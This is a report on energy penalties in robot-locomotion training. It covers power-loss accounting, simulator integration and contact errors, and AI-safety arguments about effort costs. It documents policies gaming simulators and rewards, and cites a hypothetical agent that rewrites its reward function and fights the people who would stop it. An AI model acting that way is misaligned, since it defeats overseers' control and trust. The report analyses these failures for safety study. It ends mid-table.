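Nai and colleagues did not directly compare the two finished policies. But if both comparisons hold, the policy trained on the learned model drew 12 to 17% less from the battery than the one trained on the formula. It also walked with smoother torques, and its front legs, which had pointed outward, moved closer to the body.

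Among the formula-trained policies that worked on the robot, those with larger predicted savings tended to save less in reality, and many used more power than before. This is the strongest evidence against relying on a formula, though it comes from one robot on flat ground. The way the policies were produced may also exaggerate the problem. A policy with a large predicted saving probably has a gait far from the original, and the simulator is more likely to mispredict the motion of such a gait as well as its power.

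### Where a marathon robot's energy goes

RAIBO2, a robot of a little over 40 kg built at the South Korean university KAIST, ran a full marathon in 4 hours and 20 minutes on one battery charge. It used 1,280 watt-hours, a cost of transport of 0.25 with everything included. Before the race, Lee and colleagues had traced its losses part by part, using bench tests of the motors and drive electronics and runs on a treadmill. At 3 m/s it drew about 300 watts:

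| Loss | Watts | Share | Training cost that would reflect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in the motor windings | 120.6 | 40.2% | Squared torque |
| Gear friction | 40.0 | 13.4% | Mechanical power, if the simulator includes friction |
| Switching in the motor drives | 39.9 | 13.3% | Absolute torque, roughly |
| Computers, sensors and power board | 28.7 | 9.6% | None |
| Constant draw of the motor drives | 24.0 | 8.0% | None |
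| Feet hitting the ground | 19.3 | 6.4% | Mechanical power |
| Resistance in the motor drives | 17.4 | 5.8% | Squared torque |
| Slipping feet and unexplained losses | 8.8 | 2.9% | Mechanical power |
| Magnetic losses in the motors' iron | 1.0 | 0.3% | None in common use |

Switching losses occur because the drives control the current by turning transistors on and off thousands of times a second, and each change wastes a little energy in proportion to the current. The figure for slipping is the least certain because it is the mechanical loss that remained after the researchers accounted for the others.

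Because RAIBO2 ran at constant speed on level ground, the signed mechanical power of its motors equals its losses to friction, impact and slipping, which total 68 watts. A training cost like the one Fu and colleagues publish would count that 68 watts, or 23% of what the battery supplied. In a simulator without joint friction, it would count only 28 watts, or 9%. With winding heat added, as in PACE, the count reaches 189 watts, or 63%. Most of the remaining 111 watts goes to the motor drives.

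The simulator can also get the mechanical energy wrong. Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet*, tested eight policies with eight foot springs of different stiffness, in simulation and on a robot they built. The mechanical energy per metre was roughly 25% higher on the real robot, which they attribute to motor behavior, drivetrain friction and other effects missing from the simulation. The springs still ranked in largely the same order, and the same medium-stiff spring was best in both.

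### What changes to the robot and the policy saved

Lee and colleagues reduced the losses in the table by changing the mechanics, the electronics and the reward. On the mechanical side, they used a single gear stage for the motors, with a ratio of 7.15 to 1, because each extra stage adds friction. They also kept each leg to 1.1 kg, excluding its motors, so that the feet land with less energy.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of two of the savings in the electronics. They slowed the switching from 20,000 to 15,000 times a second, which should save about 13 watts at 3 m/s because switching loss is proportional to that rate. They also doubled the thickness of the copper on the circuit boards, which removed 1.8 thousandths of an ohm from the current's path. The windings lose 120.6 watts through an effective resistance of 0.104 ohm, so each thousandth of an ohm accounts for a little over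 1 watt, and the thicker copper should save about 2 watts.

Choosing transistors was harder because those with lower resistance tend to switch more slowly. At 80 volts, a type with a resistance of 2 thousandths of an ohm lost more energy in total than one with 7 thousandths, because it took longer to switch. Reducing a resistor in its control circuit from 180 to 10 ohms shortened its switching time.

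Three of the changes that most affected the policy were in the reward. Two made the landings softer, one by penalizing the speed of the feet just before they landed and the other by penalizing abrupt changes in the force on the ground. The third counted the actual current and not just the torque, to account for magnetic saturation. Above a certain torque, the iron in a motor is nearly fully magnetized, and each further ampere adds less torque than the last. With this change, the policy used high torques less often.

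A higher body needs less torque and produces less heat, but an almost straight leg can't easily direct its push, and the foot begins to slip. At 3 m/s the robot ran stably with its legs at up to 86% of their full length and failed above that. The best height is thus a compromise between winding heat and slipping, and a training cost that leaves out heat doesn't reward the higher body for producing less of it.

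### Power that no policy can save

Some of the power goes to parts that run whether or not the robot moves. In RAIBO2, the computers, sensors and idle drives use 53 of the 300 watts. For the Go1, the size of the idle draw can be inferred from the gap between net and gross savings in the results of Nai and colleagues.

| Robot | Speed | Idle draw as a share of battery power |
|---|---|---|
| RAIBO2 | 3 m/s | 18% |
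| Go1 | 1.1 m/s | about 20% |
| Go1 | 0.5 m/s | about 30% |
| TYTAN | 0.98 m/s | 52% |
| ANYmal D | 0.85 m/s | 58% |

These shares limit how much energy training can save. If a new policy halved ANYmal D's locomotion losses again, its cost of transport would fall from 1.27 to about 1.0, and the robot would go about 26% farther on a charge. Bjelonic and colleagues conclude that better algorithms alone can't make robots as efficient as animals, and that robots also need more efficient computers, sensors and power electronics. RAIBO2's computers and sensors draw 29 watts, compared with roughly 145 for TYTAN's and 220 for ANYmal D's, though RAIBO2 has less to run because it has no cameras to guide its steps.

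Leaving idle draw out of the energy penalty does little harm when the robot follows a commanded speed. Idle draw adds the same amount at every time step whichever gait the robot uses, so it doesn't affect which gait uses the least energy. Leaving out winding heat can change which gait the penalty favors, because gaits differ in how much torque they need.

Idle draw also affects the choice of speed. Doubling the speed halves the idle energy used per metre, so the most energy-efficient speed is higher than one calculated from joint work alone. RAIBO2's total cost of transport was lowest at 3 m/s and rose at higher speeds, mainly because friction and impact losses increase steeply with speed.

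## How policies look cheap by exploiting simulators and gaps in the cost

Training favors any movement that the program counts as using little energy, which can widen the gap between the energy counted and the energy the robot uses. Three faults can make a wasteful movement look economical. The simulated physics may be wrong, so that the robot gains energy its motors never supplied. The physics may be right but lack the limits of the real motors, so that the simulated robot moves in ways the hardware cannot. Behavior that scores well only because of either fault is a *simulator exploit*. Even in an accurate simulator, the effort formula may leave out something that matters, such as joint speed or wear on the feet.

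### A spring that gains energy

A simulator advances time in small steps. Take a 1 kg mass on a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. It vibrates at ω = √(k/m) = 100 radians per second, or about 16 times a second. The simplest way to calculate its motion, the explicit Euler method, works out the new position and speed from the old ones:

x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

Here x is the stretch of the spring, v the speed and h the length of the time step. Suppose someone stretches the spring by 1 cm, which stores 0.5 joules, and lets go. In the first step of 1 millisecond, the spring accelerates the mass to 0.1 m/s, which gives the mass 0.005 joules. But the method calculates the new position from the old speed, which was zero, so the spring is still stretched by 1 cm and still holds 0.5 joules. The total energy is now 0.505 joules, 1% more than at the start, even though no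 energy was supplied.

The same thing happens at every step. Putting the two formulas into the total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², gives

E_new = E · (1 + (ωh)²)

With ω = 100 and h = 0.001, the energy grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. After 100 steps, or a tenth of a second, it has grown 2.7-fold.

The semi-implicit Euler method removes the energy growth with a small change, calculating the new speed first and using it to find the new position. The spring's energy then wobbles around its starting value. The table gives the energy relative to that value.

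| Time step | Explicit Euler, after 0.1 s | Semi-implicit Euler, at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 1.6 times | Within 3% |
| 1 ms | 2.7 times | Within about 5% |
| 5 ms | 87 times | Between 0.8 and 1.33 times |

With explicit Euler and a 1 ms step, a spring that keeps vibrating with 0.5 joules gains about 5 watts from integration error, an eighth of the power Fu and colleagues' simulated A1 used to trot. A penalty on mechanical power would not count this gain, because the penalty adds up only torque times speed at the motors. The cost of transport would fall for the same reason.

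Friction and damping can hide the error. At 100 radians per second, the error adds about 1% to the energy per millisecond, and a modest damper removes energy faster than that. But the growth rate rises with the square of the frequency, so a part that vibrates three times as fast gains energy nine times as fast. A simulator can therefore look accurate at ordinary speeds and fail when a part vibrates rapidly.

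### Why common simulators use steadier methods

MuJoCo, a simulator widely used in reinforcement learning research, does not offer explicit Euler. Its documentation calls the semi-implicit version strictly better and standard in physics simulation. *Numerical Methods Primer*, from DART, describes the same scheme as DART's default. The scheme is also called symplectic Euler, and ArtiSynth's *Mechanical Models II* notes that it conserves energy better than explicit Euler but is still unstable for stiff systems. For a simple spring, it becomes unstable when the natural frequency ω times the time step h exceeds 2. At a 5 ms step, the limit is 400 radians per second, which a light foot on hard ground can easily exceed.

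Some errors remain even in the steadier methods. MuJoCo's documentation describes a linked pendulum whose motion diverges quickly under two of the simulator's four integration methods. It loses energy under a third, and only the fourth, Runge-Kutta, conserves energy well. MuJoCo also accepts damping formulas with several coefficients, and some combinations produce a "damper" that adds energy by pushing a joint along instead of slowing it. The program leaves it to users to check for this.

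### Errors where the foot meets the ground

Contact is harder to simulate than free motion because forces change abruptly when a foot lands. Suppose a 0.2 kg foot lands at 1 m/s on ground that acts like an undamped spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. A real spring of this kind would send the foot back up at 1 m/s. If a simulator calculates the landing with semi-implicit Euler and the 5 ms steps that Kordos and colleagues used, the foot moves 5 mm per step, so it can be up to 5 mm inside the ground before any force acts on it.

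The foot leaves the ground at between 0.84 and 1.19 m/s, depending on its height at the last simulation step before landing, so its energy can fall by as much as 29% or rise by as much as 41%. The error nearly cancels when averaged over all heights, so it would be hard to notice in random landings. But a policy that controls when the foot lands can settle on the timing that gains energy. With 1 ms steps, the error is never much more than 1%.

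Real contact models are more accurate than this one, but each compromises somewhere. *CLASH* (2026) explains that exact contact equations are slow and can be unstable to solve, so simulators often replace hard contact with soft contact, which lets objects sink slightly into each other. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules an exact solution would obey. The ground can push but not pull, and it pushes only while the surfaces touch. Friction cannot exceed a fixed fraction of that push. When a foot slides, friction acts directly against the sliding and so removes as much energy as possible.

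To see which contact rules matter, Le Lidec and colleagues rewrote the contact methods of several simulators in one program and slid a cube along a flat surface, where the exact energy loss is known. With the method that MuJoCo and Drake use, the ground wrongly kept pushing on the cube as it rose. The cube began to bounce, and its energy loss differed clearly from the exact value. RaiSim, a simulator whose policies transferred early to real four-legged robots, prevents the bouncing, but its friction does not act exactly against the motion, so the cube lost too little energy. Only a method that kept all the rules closely matched the exact result. The gap between that method and the one in MuJoCo and Drake shrank in proportion to the time step.

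These tests suggest that gaits with sliding feet are among those whose energy use is easiest to underestimate. If the simulator removes too little energy from a foot that slips, dragging the foot appears to take less energy than it does. However, the test involved a cube pushed at speeds the researchers call high for robotics, and it does not show how large the error would be for a walking robot. Le Lidec and colleagues also note that Isaac Gym and Brax, two simulators built to run thousands of robots at once, use elementary contact models.

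The rules also leave some contact forces undetermined. A body standing on four points can press them outward against each other without moving, so many combinations of forces produce the same motion. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that the solver, which calculates the simulator's contact forces, determines which combination appears. The choice could affect a reward that penalizes force on the feet, even though the motion is the same.

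### Creatures that found the errors

The best-known simulator exploits come from simulated evolution, in which a program tests many variants, keeps those that score highest and breeds new variants from them. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published work on creatures made of connected blocks whose bodies and control networks evolved together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened during that work, as part of a collection of 32 accounts from researchers involved in such experiments.

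Sims first used simple Euler integration, which worked well for typical motion. When the program selected for swimming speed, some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that integration errors built up and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When it selected for jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air. Once Sims had fixed the faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The finished simulator used a fourth-order integration method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of creatures that cheated in unexpected ways.

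In a later case similar to the bouncing foot, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. At the longer time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision, and the force pushing them back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers added damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

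Learned policies exploit similar faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from machine learning. In one, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In an early version, the floor had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward with it forever, out of the seekers' sight. The researchers enclosed the floor and penalized leaving it.

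Later the hiders learned to exploit a contact error in the simulator by pushing a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could not use it. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because a rule written into the environment let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. A real robot standing on a box could not move it this way, since its feet would push the box backward as hard as they pushed the robot forward.

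These collections show that such exploits recur across methods and decades, but not how common they are, because researchers submitted the stories for being surprising. The agents were rewarded for speed, height or winning the game, not for saving energy. An exploit that gives a robot energy would also lower an effort penalty, because the motors would have less work to do.

### Movement that the motors could not produce

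Even a simulator with accurate physics has to model what the motors can do. Kordos and colleagues removed all five operational limits from their Go2 training but kept the energy penalty and terrain vision. They also tested the limits as ordinary penalties.

| Training, all with the energy penalty | Speed error | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits as constraints | 0.19 m/s | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
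| Limits as penalties | 0.20 m/s | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| No limits | 0.35 m/s | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The last column gives the violation rate for the joint and limit with the most violations, so 53.4% means that at least one joint broke one of its limits in more than half of the steps. Kordos and colleagues say the robot without limits reached its terrain level by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator.

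With this exploit, the robot's cost of transport was more than five times that of the robot trained with limits and the same energy penalty. It was also higher than the 1.18 of the robot with limits and no energy penalty. The exploit helped the robot make some progress over rough ground, but the robot with limits and the same penalty climbed further and kept closer to its commanded speed.

Removing limits only adds options, so the robot without them could in principle have learned the same trot. That trot had a smaller speed error and a lower cost of transport, so it would probably have earned more reward. Training evidently got stuck on a violent way of moving. In this experiment the limits protected the hardware and also helped the search, much as an energy penalty helped Mahankali and colleagues' robot find a faster gait.

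When the limits were penalties, the reward fell in proportion to how far the robot exceeded each limit. The robot trotted and used only slightly more energy than the one with constraints, but it broke the torque limit about 15 times as often. At worst, it exceeded the 20 N·m limit by 37.8 N·m, about 14 times the largest excess under constraints. Under a penalty, a brief torque peak lowers the reward for only a step or two, and the movement it makes possible may add more reward than the penalty removes. Under the constraints, a violation also reduces all later rewards.

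The comparison is a little unfair to penalties. Kordos and colleagues used one weight for all five limits and tried three values, of which only the middle one produced a stable trot. As the paper defines it, the penalty treats exceeding the torque limit by 1 N·m the same as exceeding the acceleration limit of 800 rad/s² by 1 rad/s². Separate weights might have kept torque within its limit more reliably, though engineers would have to tune them. The penalty results also come from three training runs, compared with twelve for the other variants.

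An engineer can instead build the limits into the simulated robot. *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020) restricted the simulated joint angles, speeds and torques to the real Valkyrie humanoid's limits, so that the policy trained only on motions the robot could make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tensegrity Robot Locomotion* (2016) shows what can happen when the simulated motors are more capable than the real ones. SUPERball, a robot made of rods held together by cables, moved faster in simulation by exploiting differences between the simulator and the real robot. When the researchers replayed the average motor commands on the real robot without feedback, it did not move in any reasonable way because its motors could not reach the same positions in the same time. The full policy, which reacted to the robot's accelerometers, did work on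 the hardware.

Rules that end an episode also limit how a policy can move. Episodes with simulated humanoids usually end when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues report that Batra and colleagues removed this rule while looking for varied gaits. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to slide on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The height rule had been part of the definition of walking, so this behavior may not have depended on any error in the simulated physics.

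### Cheap by the formula, wasteful or unsafe on the robot

Peri and colleagues ran into a gap in the cost itself when they prepared their Go2 policies for the real robot. They measured effort as the sum of absolute joint torques. They tried the usual hand-written style terms, such as rewards for time in the air and penalties on jerky commands, before turning to recordings of the manufacturer's controller. Several of the policies trained with the hand-written terms were infeasible or unsafe on hardware.

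With nothing in the reward to restrict the height of the body, one policy raised the robot as high as it could. Straightening the legs reduces knee torque because it brings each knee closer to the line between hip and foot. Suppose a 12 kg robot stands on four legs, each made of two 20 cm segments, with the hip directly above the foot. Each leg carries 29 newtons. If the thigh leans 45° from vertical, the knee is 14 cm from that line and needs 4.2 N·m of torque. At 15°, it needs only 1.5 N·m. But an almost straight leg has little room to swing, and the robot took short, rapid steps to keep up its speed.

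Standing tall can save energy, and Bjelonic and colleagues traced much of ANYmal's real saving to straighter knees. But a torque penalty does not depend on joint speed, so quick steps at low torque receive almost no penalty even though the motors lose energy to friction each time the joints turn.

Another policy, trained without any style reward, walked on two legs and dragged the other two. The penalty formula may explain this, because the sum of absolute torques is about the same whether two legs or four carry the body, and the robot saves the torque needed to swing the idle legs. A squared-torque penalty would have discouraged this gait, but neither formula penalizes wear on the dragging feet. Dragging them does increase the torque in the working legs, but only by as much as the simulated friction requires.

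In a third set-up, Peri and colleagues added a term that encourages the left and right sides to mirror each other, and the robot learned to hop. Hopping satisfies this term at every moment because both sides move together. It is less clear whether hopping saved torque. The paper does not report torque for any of the three gaits or how often each appeared. Peri and colleagues present the gaits as a difficulty of combining energy savings with style rewards. They addressed it by rewarding resemblance to recorded motion, which rules out all three without a term aimed at any one of them.

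Some policies use energy that the body already has at the start of a test. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first selected creatures for speed over land, they grew tall and stiff and fell over, sometimes adding a somersault. The simulated physics was correct, but the score ignored the energy stored in the creatures' height. Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its speed. The same effect could make a robot look more efficient in a short test. A 12 kg robot that begins 10 cm above its walking height starts with 12 joules of extra potential energy, which is what the simulated A1 used to trot about 30 cm.

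### Few cases lower the effort cost itself

There is little direct evidence of policies exploiting a flaw in the simulator or the cost to reduce their measured effort. Three cases are the tall and dragging gaits in Peri and colleagues' work and Schumacher and colleagues' human model, which could save muscle effort by standing on a locked knee.

A robot could rest on its joint stops in the same way. MuJoCo's solver treats a joint limit as a frictionless contact. The force that stops the joint comes from the simulated frame, so torque and power penalties don't count it. Resting on the stops would save energy on a real robot too, until the repeated load damaged the stops or the gears. Kordos and colleagues guard against one version of this behavior by ending the episode if a thigh joint turns beyond 1.5 radians.

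Lehman and colleagues describe closely similar cases outside robotics. Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that penalized mechanical stress. Some programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score. In another project, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever. Physicists who searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different physical law.

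Robot cases may be scarce partly because a low energy figure looks like success. A cost of transport that is 20% too low is harder to notice than a creature that shoots into the air. The clearest sign of such errors in robotics comes from Nai and colleagues' Go1, where larger savings predicted by a formula tended to go with smaller savings on the real robot. Training that exploits errors in the cost could produce this pattern.

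### Checks before trusting a low energy figure

The easiest check is to rerun the trained policy with a shorter time step. Integration and contact errors shrink with the time step, so if a gait's cost of transport rises sharply when the step is halved, the gait was probably exploiting those errors. MuJoCo's documentation calls the time step perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust.

Running a policy in a second simulator also tests the contact model, because a gait that depends on one contact method's error is unlikely to work as well under another. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) compared three simulators that calculate contact differently, while assuming that they treat motion without contact identically. Huang and colleagues used Gazebo as a second simulator for BRUCE. But if both simulators use the same motor model and effort formula, any error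 in these will affect both results.

Energy accounting tests directly for energy that the simulator has wrongly added. Over a whole stride at steady speed on level ground, the net work of the motors must equal the energy lost to friction, damping, slipping and impacts. If the motors deliver 25 joules per metre and the losses total 40, the simulator has supplied the other 15. If the net work is negative, the simulator is supplying all the energy that moves the robot. This test needs signed power, even though a training penalty based on signed power makes bouncing gaits look more efficient than they are.

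MuJoCo has a related built-in check that can recalculate the forces from the motion they produced and record any difference, which reveals a solver that stopped too early. A solver that accurately solves simplified contact equations would still pass, so this check does not replace adding up the energy.

Limits on torque, speed and acceleration are easy to check because the motor's data sheet lists the real values. Violations are worth recording on hardware too. Kordos and colleagues' bounding policy exceeded a limit in only 0.9% of steps in simulation, but in 14 to 16% on the real Go2's two obstacle courses, where the trotting policy stayed near 1%. The researchers ran only these two policies on the robot, not the one trained without limits.

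Testing on hardware removes errors in the simulated physics but not errors in how performance is measured. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady oscillation, without the capacitors normally needed. The winning circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio. Its wiring picked up signals from nearby computers that were stable enough during the 2 ms measurement to pass for an oscillation. For a walking robot, the equivalent mistake would be to calculate energy on the hardware with the same torque formula used in training. Measuring the current from the battery, as Peri and colleagues and Nai and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but still doesn't measure wear on the robot's feet.

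## Whether a cost on physical effort makes an agent safer

A penalty on effort discourages a robot from thrashing its motors. Some argue that it also protects nearby people and objects, and keeps a capable agent from taking extreme actions. Much of that argument comes from AI safety, where researchers have looked for general ways to make an agent do its task without damaging everything else.

### The case for charging for effort

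*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. If it earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its way. An engineer can penalize breaking the vase but cannot list everything else the robot might damage. The paper therefore considers a general penalty on changing the environment, or a limited "budget" of change.

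Penalizing a robot for any difference from the room's starting state gives it a reason to stop people from changing the room. Change is also hard to measure, because a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the program describes the room. A penalty on motor effort, which Amodei and colleagues do not propose, avoids both problems. Torque and joint speed have physical units, the robot can estimate them from its own motors, and the penalty does not depend on what anyone else does.

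Effort also has a natural zero. Amodei and colleagues suggest separating a robot's effects from events that would have happened anyway by comparing the outcome with one in which the robot stands in place and moves no actuators. Standing still also incurs close to the lowest effort penalty. A robot with too heavy a penalty therefore tends to fail by doing nothing, which rarely breaks anything.

A moving arm's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy by three quarters. A policy that avoids fast, forceful movement should therefore also hit things less hard.

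The most ambitious argument concerns how hard an agent tries. Jessica Taylor and colleagues (2016) imagine a system that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it has to be certain that it made them. They would prefer an agent that does "not try so hard", and they call the problem of designing one mild optimization. One proposed solution is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, but they point out a flaw. If the goal is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan the agent considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the goal.

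An agent that minimizes effort while meeting a minimum level of success has no reason to continue past that minimum, at least when the work is physical. For example, making every possible paperclip takes far more work than making 1,234,567. Bohez and colleagues' simulated Minitaur robot behaved this way on a small scale when it was trained with a minimum speed.

### A glass on the table

The least strenuous way to do a task can still be destructive. Suppose a robot arm has to press a switch just beyond the far edge of a table, 40 cm in front of its hand. A 0.3 kg glass stands in between, 20 cm from the edge. The shoulder needs 10 N·m to hold the arm out. A straight reach takes one second and pushes the glass off the table. Reaching around the glass at the same average speed takes half a second longer, and the shoulder has to hold the arm out for that time too.

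With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the glass resists with only 0.88 N. Pushing it with the hand 60 cm from the shoulder adds at most 0.53 N·m to the shoulder torque for half a second. The table compares each path with a straight reach across an empty tabletop. The assumptions are that the moving part of the arm weighs 2 kg and that lifting the hand 15 cm over the glass takes an extra half second.

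| Path | Extra squared torque, summed over time | Extra absolute mechanical work |
|---|---|---|
| Push the glass off the table | At most 5.4 | 0.18 J |
| Reach around it | 50 | About 0 |
| Lift the hand over it | About 50 | 5.9 J |

Under a squared-torque penalty, breaking the glass incurs about a ninth of the penalty for reaching around it. A penalty on mechanical power favors reaching around if there is room on one side, but if other objects leave only the path over the top, pushing the glass off incurs about a thirtieth of the penalty for sparing it. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether the glass gets broken, although neither formula contains a term for the glass.

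The glass then falls 75 cm and hits the floor with 2.2 joules, about twelve times the work the arm did on it. That energy came from the height of the table, so the motors did not supply it. Amodei and colleagues give a more extreme example, a button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. They use it to criticize a different safety measure, which scores how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. The example is just as much a problem for an effort penalty, because pressing a button with 2 newtons over 2 millimetres takes only 0.004 joules.

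Taylor et al. quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the ones it leaves out to extreme values. An arm that minimizes torque, for example, leaves out the position of the glass.

Researchers who want agents to stop maximizing give a related warning about minimizing. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a group that includes Jobst Heitzig, design an agent that has to bring certain totals into an acceptable range. An example is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Many plans meet such a target, and the agent can use that freedom to favor safer ones. But Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any safety measure outright, because unintended consequences of optimization are themselves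 a source of danger. They suggest choosing at random, with the odds tilted toward actions that score well:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−β × cost)

where β sets how strong the tilt is. If the cost is squared torque, β is 0.02 and the arm can push the glass or reach around it, it pushes the glass 71% of the time. Choosing at random is a good precaution when harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones. Here the harmful action is one of two, and the cheaper one.

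Taylor et al. describe another kind of random choice, the quantilizer, which starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as the ways people reach across a table. It picks at random from the best 1%, so it takes no action more than 100 times as often as that action occurs in the reference distribution. If people knock the glass over in one reach out of 10,000, the robot would do so in at most one out of 100. This limit depends on how careful people are with glasses, and it holds however the agent ranks the actions. Taylor et al. consider it difficult to find a reference distribution that is both safe and likely to contain a solution to the task.

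### Effort that someone else supplies

An effort penalty counts only the work of the robot's own joints, so the robot can reduce it by leaving work to people. Suppose a 33 kg humanoid has to get a 10 kg box up a flight of stairs 3 m high. Carrying it takes at least 1,265 joules, most of it to lift the robot. The robot could instead leave the box on the bottom step, where it blocks the way until someone carries it up. A 70 kg person then does about 2,350 joules of work. If the task reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot gets the same reward with almost no effort, even though the total work nearly doubles.

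Elevators, powered doors and other robots can also take over a robot's work. Often the owner wants this, as when a robot presses the button that opens a heavy door. But the penalty falls by the same amount whether or not the person or machine that takes over the work was meant to do it.

If the robot's penalty also counted the physical work that people do, the robot could raise its score by keeping them from moving, much as a penalty on all change gives it a reason to stop people from rearranging the room.

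Other proposals for limited agents have similar loopholes. Taylor et al. consider tuning a system's capabilities so that it can only do well enough, but this works only if the system does not acquire more resources or offload its computation to the outside world. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which presents the project behind the work of Dima and colleagues, acknowledges that an agent forbidden to maximize anything could still cause others to maximize, and leaves a rule against this for later.

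The closest example from robotics of an agent handing off work to avoid a penalty is mild, because the work stays within one robot. The reward that Fu, Cheng and Pathak gave their four-legged robot favored shifting work from its arm to its legs, though it penalized effort by both. To learn to hand work to a person, a robot would have to train among people, or among simulated people that respond to it.

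### Thin margins and dropped loads

Careful movement often uses more effort than the task requires. For example, the robot that holds a cup between two fingertips needs 20% more grip force when it accelerates the cup upward at 2 metres per second squared than when it holds the cup still. Gripping 20% harder from the start raises the squared torque in the finger joints by 44%. A torque penalty therefore favors the weaker grip, and a small jolt then makes the cup slip.

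Engineers can restore the extra grip force by jolting the robot during training. If dropping a cup loses 10 points and a jolt that would cause a drop comes once in 100 lifts, the extra force is worth 0.1 points per lift. The policy will keep it if the penalty for the added torque is less than that. The amount of extra force then depends on how often the jolts come in training, and a robot in a kitchen with children may be jolted more often or harder than in the simulator.

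Low effort and inaction are also not always safe. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping can be "anything but passive" for a robot carrying a heavy box. Under a torque penalty, a loaded arm incurs the smallest penalty at that moment by letting go. A humanoid that stops applying torque falls, and if the center of mass of a 33 kg robot drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 160 joules.

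### Large rewards and actions without motors

A large enough task reward will outweigh an effort penalty with a fixed weight. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives an extreme example, in which an agent earns points for making paperclips and normally makes ten per step. It can also get to the terminal where people enter its reward function and replace the function with one that gives 10^10000 points per step. The paper concludes that the agent will start a fight with the people who would stop it, even if it expects only a 1% chance of winning.

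An effort penalty would make no practical difference. RAIBO2 used about 4.6 million joules to run a marathon. If the fight took that much energy and every joule subtracted a full point, the penalty would be about 4.6 million points, which is negligible beside an expected gain of 10^9998. The new reward function would also replace the old one, including any effort penalty in it.

Rewards for walking robots are very different from this example. Rudin and colleagues' robot could earn at most 1 point for matching the commanded speed, and it could not edit its reward. The example matters for agents that have a much wider choice of actions or whose reward has no upper limit.

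A penalty on joint effort also does not restrain an agent that acts only through software, such as one that edits files or places orders, because it has no joints and its penalty is always zero. Penalizing the computer's electricity use would not help much, because a message that cancels a hospital's order takes about as much electricity as one that confirms it.

### Force and speed limits for robots beside people

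*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that factory safety standards usually express safe operation as limits on force, speed, acceleration, energy transfer or position. Energy transfer here means energy that passes into a person, which can be a tiny part of the energy the motors use.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. In 2016 its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization, added a supplement, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2016) sets out four ways of working together:

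- *Monitored stop*: the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- *Hand guiding*: a person steers the robot by hand.
- *Speed and separation monitoring*: the robot slows down or stops as a person comes closer.
- *Power and force limiting*: the robot may touch a person, but only within limits on force and pressure.

In speed and separation monitoring, the required distance between robot and person depends on how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose a person walks toward a robot arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm moves toward the person at 1 m/s and needs half a second to detect the person and stop. The person covers 0.8 m in that time and the arm up to 0.5 m, so the arm has to begin detecting and stopping when they are at least 1.3 m apart.

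The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robots installed for a particular job, incorporated most of the supplement's requirements. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, can qualify as collaborative. It contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. An effort cost could easily penalize moving the tissues more than moving the bolt. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of Part 1, which covers the robot itself, also added requirements for robots intended for collaborative use.

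*DGUV's Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the limits for power and force limiting that ISO/TS 15066 adopted. It separates clamping, in which the body part cannot escape, from a bump in free space. For most of the body, it allows twice as much force in a bump as in clamping. The last column below is an estimate of the energy that would produce the permitted force. The formula is E = F²/(2k), which treats the body part as a spring that cannot move away and uses the stiffness k that DGUV gives for test equipment.

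| Body region | Clamping force | Bump force | Energy at the limit |
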